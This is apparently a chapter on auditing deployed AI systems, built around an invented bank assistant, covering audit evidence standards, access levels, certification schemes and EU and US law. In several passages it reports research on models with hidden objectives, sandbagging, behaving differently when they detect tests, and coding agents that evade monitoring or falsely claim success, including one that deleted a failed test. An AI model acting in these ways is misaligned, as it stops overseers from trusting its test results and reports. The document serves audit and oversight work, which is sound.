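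In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. They trained the model to pursue high scores from the programs that rate answers during training, including by exploiting those programs' quirks. For example, the programs rated recipes higher if they contained chocolate. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what its developers had done. The three teams with access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which like most outside auditors could only send messages to the model and read its replies, did not find it.

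This is suggestive evidence, but there were only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The training data also included documents describing the quirks, so searching the data could reveal the answer. An objective that arose by accident might not be described in the data.

*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from December 2025, describes a later game that was harder for the auditors. UK AISI evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team prepared models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied on questions and answers alone failed when sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model. Briefly training the models on the task brought out the hidden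 ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

### What further access adds

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with only this access can see which inputs produced a failure, but can't look inside the model for the cause or search systematically for inputs that would produce other failures. Access to the model's internals makes both possible. Training data and development records show what the developer did and which problems it already knows about, so the auditor can choose better tests.

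| Kind of access | What an auditor can do with it | Who has it for the invented bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | Find failures that the chosen inputs bring out | The bank |
| White-box: weights and internal activity | Search for failures more efficiently, alter internal signals, retrain the model and test it again | The vendor |
| Training data and development records | Look for causes and for failures the developer has already found | The vendor for the model, the bank for the system prompt and documents |

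Only testers with access to a model's internals can try to remove its suspicion that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), though any tester can add a sentence saying "this is a test". *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on an experiment that tried to remove this suspicion. When the company suppressed one internal signal that distinguished tests from conversations, misaligned behaviour rose moderately and the model voiced less suspicion. Suppressing other signals, including random ones for comparison, had much smaller effects. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) conclude in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness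 has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

A model's internals can also mislead. The internal activity of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models looked sound, although many of the models had weakened refusals. Access to internals therefore supplements behavioural tests rather than replacing them.

### Levels of assurance

Access also determines how much of an audit depends on the company's own word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this visible for the most capable models:

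- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, as of January 2026, and the proposed baseline.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, reduces their reliance on company statements and covers risks across the whole company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

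Auditors would also have access to staff interviews, governance records and information about how computing power is allocated, in proportion to the level. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read some material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. Their caution about the top two levels counts in their favour, since claiming certainty would have made auditing easier to sell.

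### Evaluators inside an AI company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders who have seen the evidence can publish their conclusions instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

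Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, so they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted information. Сизов (2026) quotes these terms in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

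Redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it announced for the embedded team. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know this only because METR had kept the right to disclose it.

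For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators used a private version of the report and other non-public data. They agreed with the company that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The evaluators probably could not have reached this assessment from public documents alone.

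A bank that relies on an assessment like this should follow another rule from AS 1105 and consider how any restrictions on third-party evidence affect its reliability. The bank's auditor might cite METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk, but she could not check the redacted reasoning, and the conclusion would give her no evidence about investment advice.

### What an ordinary auditor can do

The invented bank's auditor can make her tests harder to recognise even without access to the vendor's model. She takes the wording of her scenarios from logged messages, removing names but keeping the typing errors and half-finished sentences. She gives each invented customer a plausible account history and removes the word "test" from the replica's tool names and system prompt. She mixes in questions about fees and lost cards, because a series of investment questions would reveal what she is measuring.

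Unannounced tests deal with a different problem, which is that the bank's staff could tighten the system prompt for the week of the tests if they knew the dates. The auditor therefore gets permission for a three-month period and doesn't tell the product team which days or accounts she will use. GAO tested its four chatbots covertly for a similar reason.

She can also measure how much evaluation awareness affects her results. She runs the teacher's scenario 30 times as written, then 30 times with an added line saying that the conversation is a test of the advice rule. If failures fall from 18 to 6, the assistant's behaviour clearly depends on what its input suggests about the test, and she should trust the scenarios that passed less. If the number of failures doesn't change, she learns less, since the assistant may have recognised the test in both sets of runs.

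Production logs are the best way to find what behavioural testing misses, because nobody staged those conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In around 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. A reader could catch this by comparing the announcement with the files.

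Replaying logged conversations on a new model version has a similar advantage, and Williams and colleagues adopted the method partly to reduce evaluation awareness. It is harder for a developer with an unreleased model to check whether the tests are realistic enough. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of evaluation awareness must be validated with data from real use. The bank has such data for its assistant, so it can compare test results with logged conversations of the same kind.

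### Where these objections matter little

None of this affects the refund cap, which the payment code applies to testers and customers alike. Evaluation awareness is also unlikely to be a problem for a simple filter that only labels text. The filter's developer may have tuned it to well-known test questions, but an auditor can deal with that by writing new ones.

The objections are partly valid for the advice rule because the assistant runs on a general-purpose model. Switching vendors might not help. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated. But the failures the auditor found are still valid findings, and the 300 logged conversations contained no test for the model to detect. If the assistant occasionally gives advice that she missed, the bank may find it in the next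 sample of logs and can then compensate the customer.

A developer about to release an agent that could cause irreversible damage has no such second chance. It has no logs of real use yet, and clean test results may be its main argument for release. Evidence from the model's internals and training then matters most, along with limits on the agent's permissions that hold whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

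## What makes behavioural evidence defensible?

The auditor at the invented bank has records of nine test runs in which the assistant gave forbidden investment advice. The managers responsible for the assistant may well dispute them, because accepting them would mean paying for repairs and more tests. Whether her finding withstands that challenge depends on the quality of her evidence, which auditors judge by its sufficiency, relevance and reliability.

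AS 1105, the US standard on audit evidence issued by the PCAOB, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence. Auditors need more when the risk is higher or the evidence is weaker.

Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the control under test. It depends on whether the auditor tests the control directly, when she does so and how detailed the information is. It also depends on the kind of error she is looking for. An auditor who suspects that a company has left debts out of its accounts learns little by checking the debts it has listed. Similarly, an auditor who reads only the requests the bank's assistant refused may find wrongful refusals, but will not find forbidden advice.

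The reliability of evidence depends on its source and how the auditor obtained it. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through others, and when it is an original rather than a copy. A company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over them.

AS 1105 covers audits of company accounts, so it applies to the assistant only by analogy. The IIA's standards apply directly when a bank's internal auditors examine such a system. IIA's *The IPPF* says these standards have been in force since 9 January 2025. The standards use the same three terms as AS 1105 but define sufficiency differently. Information is sufficient if another prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. A folder of 300 screenshots would not be sufficient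 if nobody could tell how the auditor had produced them.

### Four items about one rule

Suppose the invented bank's auditor has four items of evidence about the advice rule:

| Item | What it can establish | Main weakness as evidence that the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What the bank forbids | It would be the same whatever the assistant did |
| Product manager's assurance | What the manager believes | The manager is responsible for the assistant |
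| Screenshot of the content filter at its strictest setting | The setting at one moment | The filter has no category for investment advice |
| Complete record of a test | What the assistant did in one conversation | The auditor chose the conversation |

Under paragraph .17 of AS 1105, asking staff is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control is effective, even if a manager is sincere and well informed. A good interview can still tell the auditor where to look.

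The bank supplied the screenshot, but the auditor can log in to the filter's settings page and check the setting herself. The setting is still irrelevant to the advice rule, and a screenshot from every day of the year would not make it relevant.

The recorded test is the most direct evidence of how the rule operates, because it shows the assistant following or breaking the rule when it answers a customer's question. The auditor also obtained the record herself. The test is enough to show that the rule can fail, but she needs the random sample of logged conversations to show that it rarely does.

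The auditor still needs the documents. Without the policy, the recorded recommendation would not be a finding, because another bank might want its assistant to give advice. Documents can also help explain the cause. The invented bank's approval paper for the assistant names the content filter as the control over investment advice, but the vendor's list of filter categories does not include investment advice. Together, these two documents explain why nobody added a better control, although neither shows what the assistant did with the teacher's question.

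Such documents are often missing. *Can AI be Auditable?* lists incomplete development records and poor system logs among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI. Under IIA standards, an auditor who cannot obtain relevant evidence must consider whether to report that as a finding. For example, if the bank had not kept earlier versions of its system prompt, nobody could establish which instructions the assistant had in March.

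### A record that someone else can check

The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, sets a useful test for audit records. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 requires enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work, its results and its conclusions. The record must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

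For the second run of the teacher's scenario, the invented bank's auditor keeps the following:

| Part of the record | What she keeps | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | All seven messages exactly as sent | Whether the tester led the assistant to its answer |
| Output | Complete replies, retrieved passages and tool calls | Whether the report quotes the assistant fairly |
| Time | Start and end, with the time zone | Whether other logs contain the same conversation |
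| Interface | Mobile app, on the replica, from a test account | Whether a customer could have done the same |
| Versions | Model, system prompt and document store | Whether the system has changed since |
| Settings | Temperature, filter levels and tool permissions | Whether a repeat test uses the same conditions |
| Runs | Second of five; three failed and two passed | Whether the auditor picked out the failures |
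| Grading | Rubric, each grader's first verdict and the final one | How the auditor settled disagreements |
| People | Tester, reviewer and date of review | Who can answer questions about the test |

Passing runs matter as much as failures. A reader would draw very different conclusions from three failures in five attempts than from three in 5,000, and transcripts of the failures alone don't show how many attempts the tester made.

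An auditor who records which interface was tested can show when a critic's attempt to repeat the test used a different one. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Bridgman, 2026) examined four widely used chatbots through their consumer applications, so sending the same prompts through the developer interface would not repeat that test.

The auditor also has to protect the record from alteration, or from a plausible accusation of it. One common method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single character, the program will calculate a different code. The auditor exports the complete transcript, calculates its hash and sends the hash to the head of audit the same day. If the file still produces the same hash months later, the match is strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since the hash was sent, but it does not prove that the transcript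 was accurate when exported. To check that, a reviewer can compare the transcript with the bank's or the vendor's log of the conversation.

A record that outsiders can check is especially useful to an internal auditor. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### Storing harmful output

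The exact output is the best evidence, but in some tests it is also dangerous. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN. Between November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots and found that eight would help plan violence. Readers can understand that result without seeing the plans, though anyone who seriously doubts it would need to see the transcripts.

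The restricted folder in the bank's test plan can meet both needs if it records who opens each file and the report gives the transcript's reference number and hash. A qualified reviewer can then read the original under supervision. If the auditor also makes a redacted copy for wider use, a second person should compare it with the original to check that the redactions have not changed the meaning.

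The deletion date needs some thought, because the transcript is the evidence. The IIA says auditors must keep their documentation for as long as the law and the organisation's policies require, and the bank should also allow time for disputes.

Records of prompt injection tests carry a further risk because they contain instructions that have already misled one AI system. If an employee asks an AI tool to summarise a folder containing these records, the tool may follow those instructions. The auditor should keep the records away from any AI tool that can search the bank's documents.

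### Repeating a test when the answers vary

An auditor who recalculates an invoice should get the original total, but if she resends the teacher's seven messages to the assistant, she will get different wording and perhaps a different decision. So the requirement that someone else could repeat the work and get the same results needs some interpretation.

A new grader who applies the same rubric to the saved transcript should nearly always reach the same verdict. If not, the fault is in the rubric or the grading. The assistant's randomness can't explain the disagreement, because the transcript is fixed.

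New runs can only be compared by how often they fail. The teacher's scenario failed in three of five runs. Even if its true failure rate is 60%, another five runs have only a 35% chance of producing exactly three failures, and a 9% chance of producing one or none. Three failures in five runs are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the rate is 15%, there is a 44% chance that five new runs will all pass.

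The bank's engineers might therefore try the conversation five times, see no recommendation and honestly report that they could not reproduce the failure. This would not refute the auditor's record. Both sides could agree to run the conversation 30 more times on the same version. If the true failure rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no failures in those 30 runs would be less than 1%.

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed would make the answers more repeatable, but it would mean testing a configuration that customers do not use.

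Instead of repeating the teacher's conversation, a second auditor could write 60 new scenarios for the same rule. She might find different failures and still conclude that the system prompt does not reliably prevent advice. That would be more informative than a repeat because it does not depend on the first auditor's choice of scenarios. If the vendor has withdrawn the model version, nobody can repeat the test on it, and the original record is the only evidence left.

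### Claims and their scope

Judging whether evidence is sufficient requires knowing what it should support. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) sets out what an audit needs to judge whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The researchers drew 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more in response to comments.

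An audit is expected to begin with an explicit claim that identifies the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the result that would count as acceptable. The scope then states which parts of the system, kinds of disturbance and settings the audit covers, what it assumes and why it excludes anything. Evidence can come from tests, monitoring, logs, analyses and documents, but it supports the claim only for the conditions it covers. The bank therefore cannot use its clean results under pressure to defend the assistant's behaviour in long conversations.

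"Our assistant is safe" is too vague to audit. "Over the past three months, the assistant gave individual investment advice in less than 1% of customers' conversations about savings or investments" is specific enough, and the clean sample of 300 conversations narrowly supports it. "The assistant never gives individual investment advice" is also specific, and one test run disproves it. The report should include both results, because a manager who showed the board only the sample result would mislead it.

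The practitioners agreed with the requirements in 81% of their ratings. But 40% of them had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had worked on such an audit or assessment. Owotogbe and colleagues also have not tested whether following the requirements improves real audits. The list is most useful for checking whether an audit plan has left something out.

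### Correct conclusions with the wrong evidence

A report can reach the right conclusion but cite evidence unrelated to it. In a July workshop paper, *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how easily this happens when a language model writes the report.

A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages from laws and policies, using a different package of evidence for each report. Some packages contained notes and quotations from the passage. Others contained internal evidence, meaning readings that interpretability tools took from inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the 600 reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except on misuse of evidence, where lower is better.

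| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The model cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. Reports based on notes had only 3.87. Of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning that they were mostly correct about the passage but supported their conclusions with material about something else. Only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

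The misuse score of 5.00 is unsurprising, because any citation of the swapped evidence was bound to be irrelevant. The 39 reports are more worrying, because a reviewer who checked only the conclusions would have approved them. The experiment used one small model as the writer, so larger models may do better. It also did not test whether human auditors make the same mistake.

An auditor can use the swap to check her own report. Suppose she cites the filter screenshot as evidence that the bank has an effective control over investment advice. Her argument would read just as well with a screenshot of another company's filter, so the screenshot does not support it. The record of the teacher's conversation passes the check, because a conversation with another company's assistant would not support a finding about this one.

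### Combining evidence

Different kinds of evidence can fill each other's gaps, as when GAO checked the chatbots' attack plans with experts. At the invented bank, the tests show that the assistant can give advice, the logs put limits on estimates of how often it does so, and the traces and documents help explain why. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that auditors describe what each method contributed and how they combined the results.

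Several documents may provide only one kind of evidence. If the manager's monthly report, the dashboard and the board's slides all take their figures from the same filter log, an error in that log affects all three.

Under paragraph .29 of AS 1105, an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources must resolve the inconsistency and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. For example, she knows when she tested the teacher's conversation on the live service, so she can look for it in the bank's log. If it is missing, the log is incomplete, and the clean result from her random sample of 300 logged conversations is much weaker evidence. The PCAOB expects auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of company records, or the controls over them. Looking for her own test conversations is a simple way to start. She can also compare the number of model requests in the log with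 the number on the vendor's bill.

### The finding in full

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to reproduce a suspected failure and to support any claimed cause with test results. In the scenario about a fund's costs, the brochure's opening page appeared in all three failing runs and in neither of the two passing runs. If the page made no difference, this pattern would still occur by chance one time in ten. The auditor therefore runs the scenario ten more times with the opening page and ten with the table of charges. The assistant repeats the sales pitch in nine of the ten runs with the page and in none with the table, which is good evidence that the page causes the failure.

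The invented bank's finding then reads:

> **Criteria.** The assistant must never tell a customer to buy, sell or keep a particular investment or type of investment, or say that one suits the customer or anyone the customer describes. If it recommends a named fund in any test run, the bank must find the cause and test again. We agreed these criteria with the compliance department before testing. **Condition.** The assistant gave such advice in 9 of 300 test runs on a replica. The failures came from 3 of 60 scenarios, none of which involved an attempt to get past a guardrail. In one, the assistant recommended a named fund, and it did so again on the live service. It answered all the general questions it should answer. We found no individual advice in a random sample of 300 customer conversations about savings or investments from the past three months. **Cause.** The bank relied on one sentence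 in the system prompt. Its approval paper also named the content filter as a control, but the filter has no category for investment advice. In one scenario, sales copy from a fund brochure led to the advice. We did not establish what led to it in the other two. **Effect.** Customers could buy unsuitable investments because the bank appeared to recommend them, and the bank could have to compensate those customers. From the random sample, we estimate with 95% confidence that the assistant gives advice in less than 1% of conversations about savings or investments. **Limits.** The test results apply to the model, system prompt and documents listed in the appendix. We chose the scenarios to find failures, so the 3% failure rate does not describe ordinary use. We tested in two languages and had no access to the inside of the vendor's model.

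Stating the good results makes the finding harder to dismiss as one-sided. The IIA also requires an auditor's overall conclusion to acknowledge where controls are effective.

### What the bank may reply

The auditor can show the managers that the tester did not trick the assistant, because the teacher's messages describe her savings and ask which fund to choose. In the ten scenarios where testers did try to trick the assistant, it never gave advice. A successful trick would also have been a finding, since the bank's rule makes no exception for dishonest customers. The managers would have a stronger objection if the tester had used access that no customer has, such as the ability to edit the system prompt. They could also cite GAO's conclusion that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, but that is a good reason to put limits outside the model and does not excuse a bank that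 relied on one instruction.

The managers may also say that no customer would ask such a thing. The auditor can check this by searching a year of logs for long conversations in which a customer describes their finances and then asks the assistant to choose. She could read every match, since AS 1105 allows her to examine all the items in one part of a population. If she finds none, that supports the managers' claim that such requests are unlikely. The IIA expects auditors to weigh likelihood together with impact when they rank a finding, so this one would deserve a lower priority, but the assistant would still have broken the rule.

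If a manager says a problem has already been fixed, the auditor checks the change record and tests again before relying on that assurance. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour before and after a repair and checking for new weaknesses. For instance, an added instruction never to name a fund might stop the assistant from telling customers what a fund costs. The auditor therefore repeats the general questions as well as the failed scenarios. She keeps the finding in the report because customers used the assistant before the repair, and she adds the date of the repair and the new results.

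The managers may be partly right if they blame the vendor. The auditor can run the failed scenarios with the same system prompt on the vendor's previous model version, if it is still available. If the assistant fails about as often with that version, the latest update probably did not cause the problem. The requirement that Owotogbe and colleagues added after their survey covers outside components like this model. The auditor should identify these components, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how her limited access restricts her conclusion. At the bank, she can show that the model failed to follow the instruction and that none of the bank's own controls stopped the advice from reaching the customer, but she cannot explain why the model failed.

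The IIA advises auditors to record the agreed criteria so that managers cannot challenge them later. For the disagreements that remain, it requires an established procedure that lets both sides explain their positions, and suggests that each side may attach a formal statement to the report.

The auditor may also be wrong. If a final report contains a significant error, the head of internal audit must send a correction to everyone who received it. A misread transcript that reduced the invented bank's count from nine failures to eight would probably not be significant. If the tests used an outdated system prompt, the correction must withdraw the replica's results, and the finding would rest on the recommendation from the live service.

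## Do standards and laws require behaviour to be tested?

The invented bank's auditor tested the assistant because the bank wanted to know whether it followed the bank's own rule against investment advice. The board may ask whether the bank had to test the assistant, and whether it could have bought a certificate instead.

Four voluntary instruments are likely to come up. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is guidance from a group of five professional associations, including the IIA, whose framework for internal control many companies already use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explain how to check a company that uses AI services against the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. AIUC-1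 is a certification standard for AI agents from a company called AIUC. All four ask for documents, but they differ on tests:

| Instrument | Tests of behaviour | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| COSO | Before and after release, then periodically | The organisation |
| AI Controls Matrix guidelines | Regular tests, including red teaming | The organisation; the auditor checks that it did |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever checks the organisation chooses and documents | The organisation |
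| AIUC-1 | Adversarial tests every quarter | AIUC |

### COSO: outputs as claims

A generative model's output can sound confident and still be wrong, so COSO advises companies to treat it as a claim that needs validation. The auditor in the invented bank example did this when she checked the assistant's statements about refunds against the payment records.

COSO also wants companies to control prompts, thresholds and connectors (the links that supply a model with documents and data) as strictly as other system settings. Changes to these, and to the documents the model retrieves, need approval, a version history and a way to reverse them. Under this advice, someone at the invented bank would have had to approve the fund brochure both as marketing and as input to the assistant. But that person might not have guessed that the assistant would repeat the sales pitch as the bank's own view, so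 the bank would still have needed a test.

COSO recommends testing performance before and after release and repeating the tests periodically. It also recommends a new risk assessment before any significant change, including a vendor's, affects operations. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used an AI tool to find termination clauses in contracts. In the team's tests, the tool was highly accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. Quarterly monitoring later showed that a vendor's update had made the text recognition worse, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours.

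COSO's guidance is weaker on testing against attacks. It mentions simulated adversarial exercises as one of several possible evaluations, so a company could follow it without trying to get past its own guardrails.

COSO also suggests that control failures in such systems may have to be defined by acceptable ranges on several measures instead of pass or fail. The invented bank already uses ranges for two thresholds, the 1% limit on advice in real conversations and the 10% limit on refusals. A range would be harder to defend for the rule on other customers' data, because a single disclosure could harm someone and break the law.

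### Auditors who check that someone else tested

The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors a list of steps for each control. For the controls on a system's inputs and outputs, the auditor should check that the organisation regularly runs red-teaming suited to its business and uses the findings to improve the controls. For software development, the auditor should find out whether the organisation tests for prompt injection or misuse and keeps the reports.

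The organisation therefore has to test, but the auditor can complete most of these steps by reading. A red-team report is better evidence than a policy, though under the PCAOB's evidence rules it is generally weaker than a test the auditor runs herself. She could rerun a few of the reported attempts, including some the report lists as unsuccessful.

The alliance also expects an independent assessment at least once a year, and the people who manage the AI system must not control it. It warns against relying only on a provider's audits, so a vendor's certificate would not be enough for the invented bank. The alliance treats companies that provide AI applications as a separate group from those that use them, but a bank that builds its own assistant on a vendor's model may belong to both.

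### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. One of its controls covers verification and validation. An organisation that applies this control must define and document how it checks its AI systems, but it chooses the tests and the acceptable results.

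An outside certification body can then audit the management system and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, including the competence of their auditors. These requirements should make certificates more consistent, but certification is still not a product test.

If the invented bank applied for a certificate the week after its auditor found nine failing runs, it could still be certified. A bank that tested its assistant, recorded the failures, found a cause and scheduled repairs would have good evidence that its management system works. It could deserve the certificate while the assistant was still recommending funds to customers.

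A buyer who receives such a certificate should therefore ask which parts of the organisation it covers, which controls the organisation left out and why, and what its latest tests found. A certified organisation is more likely to be able to answer these questions.

### A certificate that requires tests

AIUC-1 applies to a specific AI system or product and requires quarterly red teaming, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*. Ada sells AI customer service agents, which are much like the invented bank's assistant.

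The AIUC certification scheme combines outside tests with a review of documents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the company close any gaps in its policies, practices and technology. AIUC then tests the system in production for risks such as invented facts, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs, and an independent auditor evaluates the evidence. BSI, a British standards and certification body, audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

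This is much closer to what the bank's board wants, but investment advice is not among the risks in that description. The board would need to know whether AIUC had tested the bank's own rule. It should also ask how many attempts AIUC made and how many succeeded. If AIUC helped the bank prepare for the test, it has some interest in the bank passing. The independent audit reduces this problem if the auditor examines how AIUC tested, rather than just confirming that it did.

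### European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but many of its duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added two bans. It did not change the date when the duties for general-purpose models start to apply, which is in the original Article 113, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*.

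| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans in Article 5 | Systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 15, for Annex III systems | Uses such as employment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
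| Article 15, for Annex I systems | AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

**Article 15** requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). It does not specify a test, but Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Providers must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, so a buyer can compare the stated figure with its own results.

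High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the text published by the legal consultancy activeMind.legal. This seems to cover someone who plants an instruction in a document. It is less clear whether it covers a customer who jailbreaks an assistant she is allowed to use.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55. One difficulty is that the Act does not define "appropriate" in numbers, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The lack of finished standards was one of the main reasons for the postponement.

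The invented bank's assistant answers questions and refunds fees, so it is probably not high-risk, even if the bank has customers in the EU. A system that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be high-risk, as the National Law Review's list of affected uses indicates. The bank would then have to test that system, document it and judge for itself whether the system complied. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body.

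However, the amended Act would help the bank by requiring it and its vendor to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the bank needs to comply. A breach of this duty can now lead to a fine.

A provider's documents can also affect whether its system counts as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft Commission guidance under which providers of multi-purpose systems must consistently exclude high-risk uses in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or take on the high-risk duties. For regulated products and their safety components, the draft also takes realistic failures into account, so a provider could not rely on the stated purpose alone.

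The new bans come closest to making a system's behaviour the legal test. A provider can break them without intending its system to produce the forbidden material, if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, prompt guardrails and output filters. It describes them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways.

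The regulation prescribes no particular test, but a provider could hardly demonstrate this with a list of filters. Auditors should not improvise such tests, because producing the material may be a crime. For child sexual abuse material, the regulation recognises red teaming as a legitimate purpose where national law provides a defence, so testers need legal advice before testing.

**Article 55** requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act, as adopted, presumes systemic risk for any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must do this testing to find risks to society as a whole, so a bank that builds on such a model would learn little from the results about its own advice rule.

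The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to evaluating their most capable models and, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate them too. Signing the code does not prove compliance, and the European Union says in its 2026 amendments that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

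Regulators can also examine AI systems themselves. When one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office can generally order the company to provide access to the system, and can appoint independent experts and auditors.

### United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to test chatbots before release. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about a product, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

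A company that advertises a safeguard as effective may need test results to substantiate that claim, even though no law requires the test itself.

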